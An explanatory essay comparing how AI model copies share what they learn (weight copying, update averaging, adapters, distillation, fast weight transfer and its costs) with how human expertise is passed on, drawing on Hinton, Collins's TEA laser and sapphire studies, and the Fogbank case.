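# How AI instances share what they learn: copying skills, pooling experience and merging weights

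## What can be copied between AI systems, and why it is thought to matter

Knowledge sharing between AI systems is the transfer of what one running copy of a model has learned to other copies or to other models. It is possible because a trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can duplicate the model exactly. Engineers can also add, subtract and average the numbers in related files, which sometimes combines what the models have learned. People must instead teach each other through speech, writing and demonstration. Several writers have argued that this difference would give digital minds a large advantage over human ones. The best-known version of the argument is from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate in physics.

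### An AI accountant learns a rule

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and Hinton usually speaks of a trillion of them in a large model. Training sets the weights. Hinton explained the process to the television host Jon Stewart in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed. The weights start as small random numbers. The network produces an answer for each example in a batch, and a procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight at once, whether raising or lowering it a little would bring the answers closer to the right ones. The examples come in batches because a change that helps with one can make others worse. All the weights are then adjusted slightly, and the cycle repeats many times. For a language model, the examples are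 stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word.

Suppose a firm uses a language model trained in this way as an accountant. It runs fifty instances, or running copies with the same weights, and each handles different suppliers. The finance director tells one instance that equipment costing under $2,000 counts as an expense and more expensive equipment counts as an asset. The instance follows the rule for the rest of the session, but its weights don't change. The rule is only in its context, the text the model is working from. When the session ends, the context is lost unless somebody saves it, and the other forty-nine instances never had it. The software company Workday notes that standard setups freeze a model's weights while it processes a sequence. It quotes Hinton as saying that models are missing "fast weights", connections that would adapt on the spot as those in a brain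 do.

To make the lesson last, the firm can write the rule into a memory store, a set of saved notes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) can read and add to across sessions. The rule is then in every instance's context the next day. Or the firm can fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower body of data, here a few thousand past invoices with the correct entries. Each step of this training computes an update, a change to the weights derived from some experience or data. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the overall weight change, also called a task vector or diff vector in papers. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small add-on of extra weights; the usual kind is LoRA. A copy of a base model with further training in one domain, such as this accountant,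 is a specialist.

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities a model already has. After weeks of training only on this firm's invoices, the accountant may do worse at payroll tax, or at writing a civil letter to a late payer. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Interference is the damage that learning one thing does to another because both use the same weights. Forgetting and interference both hinder continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from a stream of new experience after its initial training without losing what it learned before.

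### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton told Stewart that he reached his view at the beginning of 2023, partly through work on running neural networks on analogue hardware. The abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* describes the trade-off that this work exposed. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but this allows different machines to run exactly the same model. An analogue computer could use very little power if it exploited the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does, but what it learned would then work only on those circuits. Hinton calls such computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger analogue machine can acquire the knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which he compares to education and calls slow and painful. A digital model is "immortal" in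 the sense that new hardware can run it for as long as somebody keeps the weights.

Immortality is the lesser half of the argument. The other half concerns learning. Thousands of identical copies can study different datasets, and each can work out how it would change its weights to absorb what it saw. All of them then adopt the average of the proposed changes. If $w$ stands for the weights that the copies share at the start, and $\Delta_i$ for the change that copy $i$ computes, then each of $N$ copies ends up with

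$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w+\Delta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the plain average of the $N$ altered sets of weights. Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging weight changes and sometimes, as in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, of averaging weights. The two are equivalent only because every copy started from the same $w$.

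Brains do not meet this condition. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in another interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that a full list of the connection strengths in Bartlett's brain would be of no use to Hinton, whose neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. Stewart asked why identical copies would not all propose the same change. Hinton answered that they would if they saw the same data. The gain comes entirely from the copies seeing different things, so copies that process near-identical data, such as similar stacks of invoices, have little to give one another.

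Hinton estimates that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, and he credits this kind of sharing. He infers that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon produce something much more intelligent than people. He therefore regards how to keep such systems from ever wanting control as the most urgent research question in AI. The chatbot example supports a narrower claim than his conclusion needs, because it concerns copies that pool their changes during a training run. Once the fifty accountants are at work, their weights are frozen and they share nothing until somebody collects their experience and trains on it. Experiments would have to show whether averaging still works after copies have learned separately for weeks.

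### Earlier versions of the idea

The argument predates today's language models. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveyed the advantages that an artificial intelligence or an "upload", a human mind moved onto a computer, might have over a human mind. One was that digital minds can be copied. A human child needs nine months of gestation and then two or three decades before it can do productive work, at a cost in the United States of $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years, whereas another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. A second advantage was communication, since copies with very similar concepts would misunderstand each other less. A third was the transfer of skills, which Sotala treats as copying part of a mind. To the extent that skills come in separable modules, a mind that had mastered a skill could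 pass it to all the others.

Sotala added that most of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Copying a whole neural network requires no understanding of it, but extracting a single skill is harder, because the accountant's rule about equipment isn't stored in a labelled place among the trillion weights. An adapter is perhaps the closest thing to Sotala's skill module, but it works only on top of the base model it was made for.

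The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, he imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that every instance knows whatever any instance learned in the previous hour. He adds that direct transfer of memories requires standardised formats, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences. The word "database" makes sharing sound easier than it is for neural networks. A database can store two new entries separately, but two updates to the same weights change the same numbers, and their sum may serve neither purpose well.

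### Counting bits

Hinton often measures the gap in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He told Bartlett that a sentence holds maybe 100 bits and that people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second, while digital copies share trillions of bits a second, which makes them "billions of times better" at sharing information.

A trillion weights at 16 bits each, a common precision, come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. At 100 bits per sentence, that is 160 billion sentences, which would take a person speaking at 10 bits a second about 50,000 years to say. A network link carrying 100 gigabits a second would move the whole file in 160 seconds, ten billion times faster. Hinton's "billions" is therefore right on these assumptions. His other figures are lower. The Bristol abstract gives "millions of times", and in a remark that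 CEOInterviews quotes, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, which is roughly one bit per connection instead of sixteen. These figures are illustrations of scale, not measurements.

A more serious problem is that Hinton's 100 bits for a sentence measure information, while his trillions of bits measure storage, which doesn't show how much was learned. Suppose one AI accountant trains on a single corrected invoice. The update may change every weight, and sending it in full takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. But a second instance with the same starting weights and the same training procedure (including random choices) could compute the identical update from the invoice itself, which is a few thousand bits of text. The update depends only on the invoice and on things the receiver already has, so it gives the receiver no more information about the world than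 the invoice does, however large it is.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers a rough guide to how much information experience holds. It puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 10¹² weights and its training data at about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), which works out at around 3 bits of storage in the model per token. At that rate, an AI accountant that trains on 100,000 tokens of the firm's paperwork takes in about 300,000 bits. This equals 3,000 of Hinton's sentences, about what one would expect from a book-length document, and is some 50 million times smaller than the file of weights.

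The yield can be far lower in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the score is a single number, often just success or failure, given at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit. A thousand instances with one graded attempt each would together collect at most 1,000 bits from their grades, the amount of information in ten sentences.

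*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, an extremely small adapter, and found that updates of often less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) came close to the performance of full fine-tuning. The result holds only for reinforcement learning on large models, and the method worked less well with smaller models or other kinds of training. Such small updates are probably enough because a large model already has most of the ability and the training only brings it out. The result does not show that a firm's whole body of practice, including facts that were not in the model's training data, would fit in a kilobyte.

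The objection rules out the factor of billions but weakens the practical advantage much less. If fifty accountants each work through a different year of records, and their updates combine well, each benefits from all fifty years after reading only one. An update also saves the receiver computation, which a count of bits doesn't measure. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays millions of games against itself learns many consequences of those rules that no reader could work out in a lifetime. Copying its weights gives another system the results of that practice without replaying the games.

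### Weights, raw experience and text

The accountant's learning can travel in three forms, and they differ most in who can use them.

Weights carry everything the network has learned, including whatever nobody could put into words, and a copy works as soon as it loads. But the receiving network must have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of units and connections, because each weight belongs to a particular place in it. Merging, which combines several models by arithmetic on their weights without further training, normally also requires the models to descend from the same base model. The accountant's adapter would be useless on another company's model. This barrier may prove lower than it looks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) describes new work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the internal representations of different language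 models are similar enough for a simple rotation and rescaling to relate them. But representations are patterns of activity that a network produces as it runs, and being able to translate them doesn't yet make it possible to load one model's weights into another.

Raw experience means the record of what happened: the invoices, the entries the accountant proposed, and the finance director's corrections. Any model that can read the format can train on it, including one with a different architecture or one that nobody has built yet. But the receiving model has to repeat the training, and the record may not suit it perfectly. A model that chooses actions, for a robot or a software agent, is called a policy, and some training methods work best on on-policy data, which is produced by the version being trained. Old records from a different model are not on-policy. A model's outputs can also serve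 as training data. In distillation, one model (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), and the two need not be built alike. This is essentially the procedure Hinton prescribes for his mortal computers, and although it is slow, it works between different models.

Text can be shared most widely. Any language model can read a note that equipment under $2,000 counts as an expense, and the finance director can read, correct or delete it. The note takes effect without any training. But it takes up context each time an instance uses it, and text holds only what somebody managed to write down. The ability to spot fraudulent invoices, learned from ten thousand of them, may be impossible to put fully into words. Human experts have no weights to send, so they can pass on that sort of skill only slowly.

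## How human expertise is passed on: the TEA laser

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins tried to find every British laboratory that was building a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. He found seven, and later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited a study of how skill is passed on because it was easy to tell whether one worked. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone.

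### Twelve laboratories and one laser

A gas laser can produce more power if the gas is at higher pressure. But above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, an electric current tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the current across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

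The first journal article on the laser appeared in June 1970, and many more followed. Several laboratories tried to build one from articles, preprints and internal reports, and failed. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long stay. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

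Lasers were hard to copy partly because the successful builders didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian scientist could tell only from previous experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (its opposition to changes in current), which people then thought insignificant. Builders could also make a detail seem more important than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

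Secrecy complicates the finding because the laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and he was describing a policy. So the study can't fully separate knowledge the builders were unable to write down from knowledge they chose to withhold. Collins also chose a new experimental field because its craft knowledge would be unusually visible, and he accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without help.

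### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's later case involved a more willing teacher. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such a material adds less noise to the signal. The measure of this is the quality factor, $Q$:

$$Q = 2\pi\,\frac{\text{energy stored}}{\text{energy lost per cycle}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{Q}{\pi f}$$

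Here $\tau$ is the time in which a vibration of frequency $f$ falls to about 37% of its starting amplitude. For some twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported $Q$ values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸. The test crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that $Q$, $\tau$ would be 53 minutes. Nobody outside Moscow had measured a $Q$ above about 5 × 10⁷, at which $\tau$ would be less than seven minutes.

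Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group at Glasgow University that was trying to close the gap. In the summer of 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The group then worked for three weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind and tried twenty ways of suspending it, before he told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They went on believing him because they had watched him work. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the team measured a $Q$ above 10⁸. A member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

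Much of what they had learned concerned the thread that held the crystal, since any energy that leaks into the thread lowers the reading. Checkhov used fine silk where the Glasgow physicists had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread as short as he could. He greased it with lard, or by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also made tiny changes to the set-up for days before accepting a number that the Glasgow physicists would have accepted after a morning.

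Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to missing know-how. The Cold War had also kept the two communities apart, and some Western scientists suspected that the Russians had special crystals, or simply didn't trust their results. An Australian group reported replicating the measurement independently in July 1999, so personal visits were not the only way to learn it. The three visits of a week each, spread over a year, are probably a better guide than the delay to how long the teaching takes, though the people on both sides were already expert physicists.

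### Why a skill resists writing

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but do not, or cannot, put into words. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. The rule is correct and complete, but only practice can train the learner's muscles and balance to follow it in a fraction of a second.

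Other skills are never written down because the expert doesn't notice them. The transformer in the TEA laser is an example. A visitor can pick up such a habit without either person realising that anything important was passed on. A related difficulty, which Collins calls mismatched salience, arises when the expert could easily explain something but doesn't know that the learner needs to hear it. Anyone who looked could see the length of Checkhov's thread, but the Glasgow group had chosen longer threads because the eventual detectors would use them, and had no reason to ask about length.

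Sometimes experts notice a detail that matters but can't put it into words. Braginsky's own book mentions pork fat at the points where the thread touches the crystal, but it doesn't specify how much because there are no words for such amounts. Too little fat makes the thread stick and slip, and too much lets the crystal wobble. A Glasgow physicist judged the right amount by the look of the band that the thread left behind.

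These obstacles call for different remedies. Better questions or a longer article would have conveyed the thread's length. Collins also proposes that experimenters publish how many attempts a result took, so others know how long to keep trying. Neither remedy would pass on a physical skill such as riding a bicycle.

### The cost of starting from a novice

An American general surgeon typically spends four years at college, four at medical school and at least five in residency, the supervised hospital training in which junior doctors operate under senior ones. Residents must take part in at least 850 major operations before they qualify. Each new surgeon has to go through the same training, which takes at least thirteen years.

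Preparation for research has grown longer. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Age and Great Invention* (2010), studied Nobel laureates and noted inventors and estimated that they began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. They did not make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age. Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add to what is known. Some of the delay could also be due to degrees becoming longer for other reasons.

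Teaching also takes time from the teacher's own work. One of the inventors of the TEA laser told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demands for lectures and conference appearances halted his development programme for that whole year.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines how scientists fare after an expert they worked with dies. When 112 eminent life scientists died early and unexpectedly, their coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close the coauthors' research topics were to the dead scientist's than on how near they had worked to each other, which suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas more than help at the bench. They still kept more than nine-tenths of their output, so most of the knowledge they needed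 was already in their own heads or in print.

### Whether a whole skill can disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a much larger claim in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned how from the old, the weapons would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Their evidence, which they summarised for a newspaper in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, includes two attempts at copying. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American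 bomb.

Both countries also had to produce plutonium, the Soviet Union in an economy wrecked by war, so the missing skill explains only part of the delays. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. They claim that the knowledge would have to be learned again, not that it would be lost for good.

A case that came to light later tests this on a smaller scale. Fogbank is a secret material in some American warheads. The US government stopped making it after a decision in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency now responsible for the warheads, later needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76 warhead. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the NNSA spent $69 million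 on Fogbank production problems. The GAO said the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe but agreed that the retirements had made the work harder.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that most of the original staff were no longer available and the engineers reconstructed the process from historical records. The Los Alamos account explained that the old process gave poor results at first because modern cleaning of the raw material removed an impurity the process depended on. The original makers had never known the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of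 what they believed they were doing would have left it out. The agency got production working again and described the new material as at least as good as the old. People with some records and a reason to persist could therefore recover, with effort, a skill that had lapsed for more than a decade.

### What people do well

People can learn from little data. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. GPT-4's training data was about 100,000 times larger. The comparison is loose, because the child has also had sights, sounds and a body to learn from. Still, the 850 operations of a surgical residency would be a tiny training set.

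Learners also choose what to keep. The laboratory with the banister rail did well because it did not share the source laboratory's mistaken belief that electrodes had to be precise. An exact copy of the source laboratory's expertise would have included that mistake. Learners can also reject good lessons, as Western physicists did when they doubted the Moscow measurements.

People can learn much of a skill from writing and schooling, even when they have to visit an expert to learn the rest. Every laboratory in Collins's laser study started from physics that its members had learned in class and from books, and most of the British scientists first heard that the laser was possible from a short note in *New Scientist*. Good records can remain useful for decades after the careers of the people who wrote them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses the detailed production records of Rocky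 Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. People can also buy the product of a skill instead of learning it. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, so their customers did not need to know how to make one.

### An expert that could be copied

MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as what people can formulate in words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means". People can share a skill this way only after somebody has put it into words, but copying a file of weights skips that step. If Checkhov had been a trained model operating the apparatus, Glasgow could have received his feel for the right amount of grease, and the habits he had never noticed, as soon as the file arrived. The inventor of the TEA laser would not have lost a year to travel, and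 skills would have survived a retirement as long as somebody kept the file. Rivalry would still be a barrier, because a laboratory that holds back details from visitors can also hold back its weights.

Some of an expert's knowledge would also gradually go out of date in a copy that stopped taking part in society. Collins later argued, in a book that Taber reviewed, that an important part of tacit knowledge lies in society and that individuals draw on it as speakers draw on a living language.

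Copying doesn't shorten the first acquisition of a skill either. Somebody had to try rows of fins, then add trigger wires, and find that the improved laser worked for reasons quite different from the ones that had led them to build it. One of its developers told Collins he had four theories of how it worked, which contradicted each other. A high-quality sapphire crystal has to ring for about 20 minutes to give a good measurement, whoever or whatever is watching, and a thousand copies of an expert would need a thousand sets of apparatus to make their measurements at once. Equipment also differs between laboratories. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. A copied expert sent there would have known everything learned on the original machine but would still have had to find out how this one differed.

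## Copying a trained model to thousands of machines

During reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly copy a model's weights between machines, because the copies that attempt the tasks need the training program's latest weights before each new round. While they wait, the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models, may sit idle. Several groups have therefore worked on speeding up this step and published their timings.

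### Kimi K2 in twenty seconds

Kimi K2 is a language model with about a trillion weights, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. At one byte per weight, it takes up about a terabyte. No single GPU can hold that much, so each running copy is spread across a group of them. *Checkpoint Engine*, the documentation for Moonshot's copying software, reports that updating the model across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds, while the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives a time of less than 30 seconds.

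The software first gathers a description of every block of weights and plans the transfer. Each machine copies its part of the new weights from ordinary memory into GPU memory. The machines then broadcast these parts to one another, so the complete set passes through every machine. In the final step, called the reload, each GPU keeps only the portion it needs. The software sends the weights in large chunks, and the GPUs reload one chunk while the next is arriving.

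This method sends several times more data than necessary. Moonshot accepted this because the training program and the running copies divide the weights among their GPUs differently, and with a full broadcast neither needs information about the other's layout.

An early version of Kimi K2's parameter update took up to ten minutes, according to Moonshot AI's *How Kimi K2 Achieves Efficient RL Parameter Updates*. It sent each block of weights separately, and so many small messages added enormous overhead. Packing the blocks into chunks and overlapping the broadcast with the reload cut the time to two minutes. The whole cluster was still waiting for one machine at a time to load its GPU. The engineers had all the machines load at once and fixed some delays in the software that runs the model, which cut the time to 20 seconds. The minimum for this method is about 10 seconds, because the network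 carries roughly a tenth of the file per second.

The tests in the documentation go up to 256 GPUs, not thousands. Sixteen copies of Kimi K2, on 16 GPUs each, received new weights in 16.0 seconds after 1.2 seconds of planning. A single copy took 14.4 seconds, so updating all sixteen took only 12% longer. Machines in a broadcast pass the data along to each other, so no machine has to send it separately to all the rest. That makes 20 seconds for thousands of GPUs plausible. But at 16 GPUs per copy, 3,200 GPUs hold only 200 copies.

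### Faster transfers

Sending each GPU only the weights it needs can be faster than broadcasting them all. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes software from the search company Perplexity that works out in advance which training GPU should send which weights where. The training GPUs then write directly into the memory of the receiving GPUs. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that a similar method cut the time to update Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to about 7. With one model of 30 billion weights, however, preparing the data took so long that the old broadcast was quicker. *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that direct transfer cut the time for a larger file, the 1.6 terabytes of GLM-5.2 at two bytes per weight, from 86 seconds to 3.9.

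| Source | Model | Data | Receiving GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Checkpoint Engine* | Kimi K2 | about 1 TB | 256 | 16.0 s |
| *fabric-lib* | Kimi K2 | about 1 TB | 128 | 1.2 s |
| Prime Intellect | GLM-5.2 | 1.6 TB | 32 | 3.9 s |

The comparison is rough, since the faster systems had fewer GPUs to update and the hardware differed. But in both faster systems, the network was no longer the main delay. Prime Intellect calculated that each of its 32 receiving GPUs needed about 50 gigabytes over a link carrying 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer would take about one second at full speed. Much of the remaining time was spent coordinating a pause across all the GPUs. When the engineers made the GPUs check for a pause more often, the total time fell from 9.3 seconds to 3.9. Perplexity's software spent 0.36 of its 1.2 seconds waiting for other GPUs and another 0.52 seconds reassembling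 weights that the training program had split up.

Starting a new copy takes longer than updating one that is already running. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a file of 806 gibibytes, from a running copy to a new one in under 10 seconds. The new copy took 1 minute 44 seconds in total to become ready for requests, because the software also has to prepare routines for its chip. Each new copy can then be a source for others. If every copy started one more in each round, ten rounds would turn one copy into 1,024 in about 17 minutes, provided the GPUs were already available.

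Links between data centres are slower, so NVIDIA is testing transfers that send only the difference between the old and new weights. Cursor, a coding company that ships new versions of its model every few hours, has used the same technique.

### The price of a copy

The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train an open model with 671 billion weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of those hours went to a run of just under two months on 2,048 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and trial runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a much smaller open model, criticizes such single figures and gives the full time its cluster was occupied, including crashes and restarts. That was 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at the same price.

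According to Willison (2024), the DeepSeek-V3 file takes up 687.9 gigabytes. In Moonshot's tests, sixteen copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the same size, received their weights in about 12 seconds on 256 GPUs, including planning time. That used 0.86 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.73 at $2 per GPU-hour, or 11 cents a copy. Training cost about 50 million times as much as one copy. This ratio is approximate because training and copying used different types of GPU, and including DeepSeek's earlier research would make it larger.

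The main expense is running the copies. Each copy runs on sixteen GPUs, which at $2 an hour each come to $32 an hour, and a thousand copies would use as many GPU-hours in a week as the whole training run did. Newer models can need just as many GPUs. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes fitting one copy of Moonshot's later model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, onto two machines with eight GPUs each.

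### Why a private version is expensive to run

One loaded copy of the weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. The fifty AI accountants from the first section can therefore all run on the same copy, and other customers of the model can use it too. But if their firm fine-tunes the full weights, it needs its own copy.

To produce the next token of a conversation, a GPU reads weights from its memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far. It can do this for a whole batch of conversations together, reading each weight once and using it many times. Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, explained the arithmetic in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. As the reading notes *token economics* (2026) put it, each step takes at least as long as the slower of two things, reading the weights and doing the multiplications. A larger batch needs more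 multiplications but hardly any more reading. The GPU is fully used once the two times are equal:

$$\frac{B\,N_{\text{active}}}{C} = \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B = \frac{C}{M}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}} \approx 300\cdot\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of conversations in the batch, $C$ is how many multiplications the chip can do per second, and $M$ is how many weights it can read per second. On current chips $C/M$ is about 300. $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of weights in the model, and $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number that each token uses. The two differ in DeepSeek-V3 because it is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

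In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the efficient batch size for a model like DeepSeek-V3 above 2,400. The study cards for the interview, *Reiner Pope*, give the calculation as 300 × 8, where 8 is the ratio of total experts (256) to active ones (32). But Willison notes that the model uses 8 of its 256 experts per token, and DeepSeek counts 37 billion active weights out of 671 billion. Multiplying 300 by the ratio of total to active weights gives about 5,400. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 49 billion active weights out of 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gives about 9,800. So 2,400 is probably too low, and the threshold has risen as models use a smaller share of their weights for each token.

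Patel also estimates that a single user with a private version would get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency. The same arithmetic supports this. A lone conversation needs only the active weights, but the GPU does one multiplication with each weight it reads when it could do 300 in the same time. Measurements of Kimi K3 by LMSYS (2026) also suggest a large gap. A single conversation ran at about 113 tokens a second, while a batched set-up produced 2,808 tokens a second per GPU. If the first test used eight GPUs, the batched set-up produced about 200 times as many tokens per GPU. Guessing several tokens ahead raised the single conversation to 423 tokens a second, which would narrow the gap to about 50 times.

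Fifty accountants working at once would hold far fewer than 5,400 conversations and use about 1% of the chips' capacity for arithmetic. Patel concludes that private weights favour large organisations, whose staff and agents can fill a batch by themselves.

### Adapters

An adapter lets customers have their own version of a model and still share the base weights. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, give the standard formula for LoRA. For one layer of the network, with weights arranged in a table $W$,

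$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ has a row for each output of the layer and a column for each input. Training leaves it alone and adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which are long and thin. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and an adapter of rank 16. $A$ turns the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and $B$ turns those into 4,096 corrections to the outputs:

$$\underbrace{4096 \times 4096}_{W} = 16{,}777{,}216 \qquad \underbrace{4096 \times 16}_{B} + \underbrace{16 \times 4096}_{A} = 131{,}072$$

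The adapter has 128 times fewer weights than the layer it changes, but all its corrections have to be combinations of 16 patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight independently.

A server doesn't have to add $BA$ to $W$ before using it. For an input $x$,

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

and the first term is the same calculation for everybody. Suppose a hundred firms each have an adapter for the same base model. The GPU multiplies all their inputs by $W$ in one large batch, computes each firm's small correction with that firm's own $A$ and $B$, and adds it on. With layers of this size, 128 adapters take up as much memory as one more copy of the base model. Adapters that nobody is using can stay in cheaper memory until a request comes in. A rarely used adapter has a batch problem of its own, since the GPU reads it for only a few conversations, but there is less than a hundredth as much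 to read.

So the cost of private versions depends on how much an adapter can hold. Patel's estimate applies only if a company's information won't fit in one. The evidence that adapters can hold skills is encouraging. LMSYS trained an adapter for Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning, and in 12 hours the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. But like the TinyLoRA result, this is little evidence of how many facts about a particular firm would fit.

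Making an adapter normally takes a training run. Zhao and colleagues trained a second network that reads written instructions for a skill and produces an adapter in a single pass. On simulated household tasks, a model with 8 billion weights had a success rate of 93% with these adapters, 17.5 percentage points higher than with the same instructions in its context. On a broader test of agents using skills, three small models gained only 0.04 to 6.4 points. If the method improves, the finance director's note about equipment could become part of the accountant's weights without anyone preparing training data. This would work only for the base model the second network was trained for.

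### What a new copy doesn't know

Copying a trained model adds nothing to what it has learned. If an AI accountant mishandles leased equipment, a thousand copies of it will make the same mistake. A correction can reach all of them in seconds, but somebody has to notice the mistake first.

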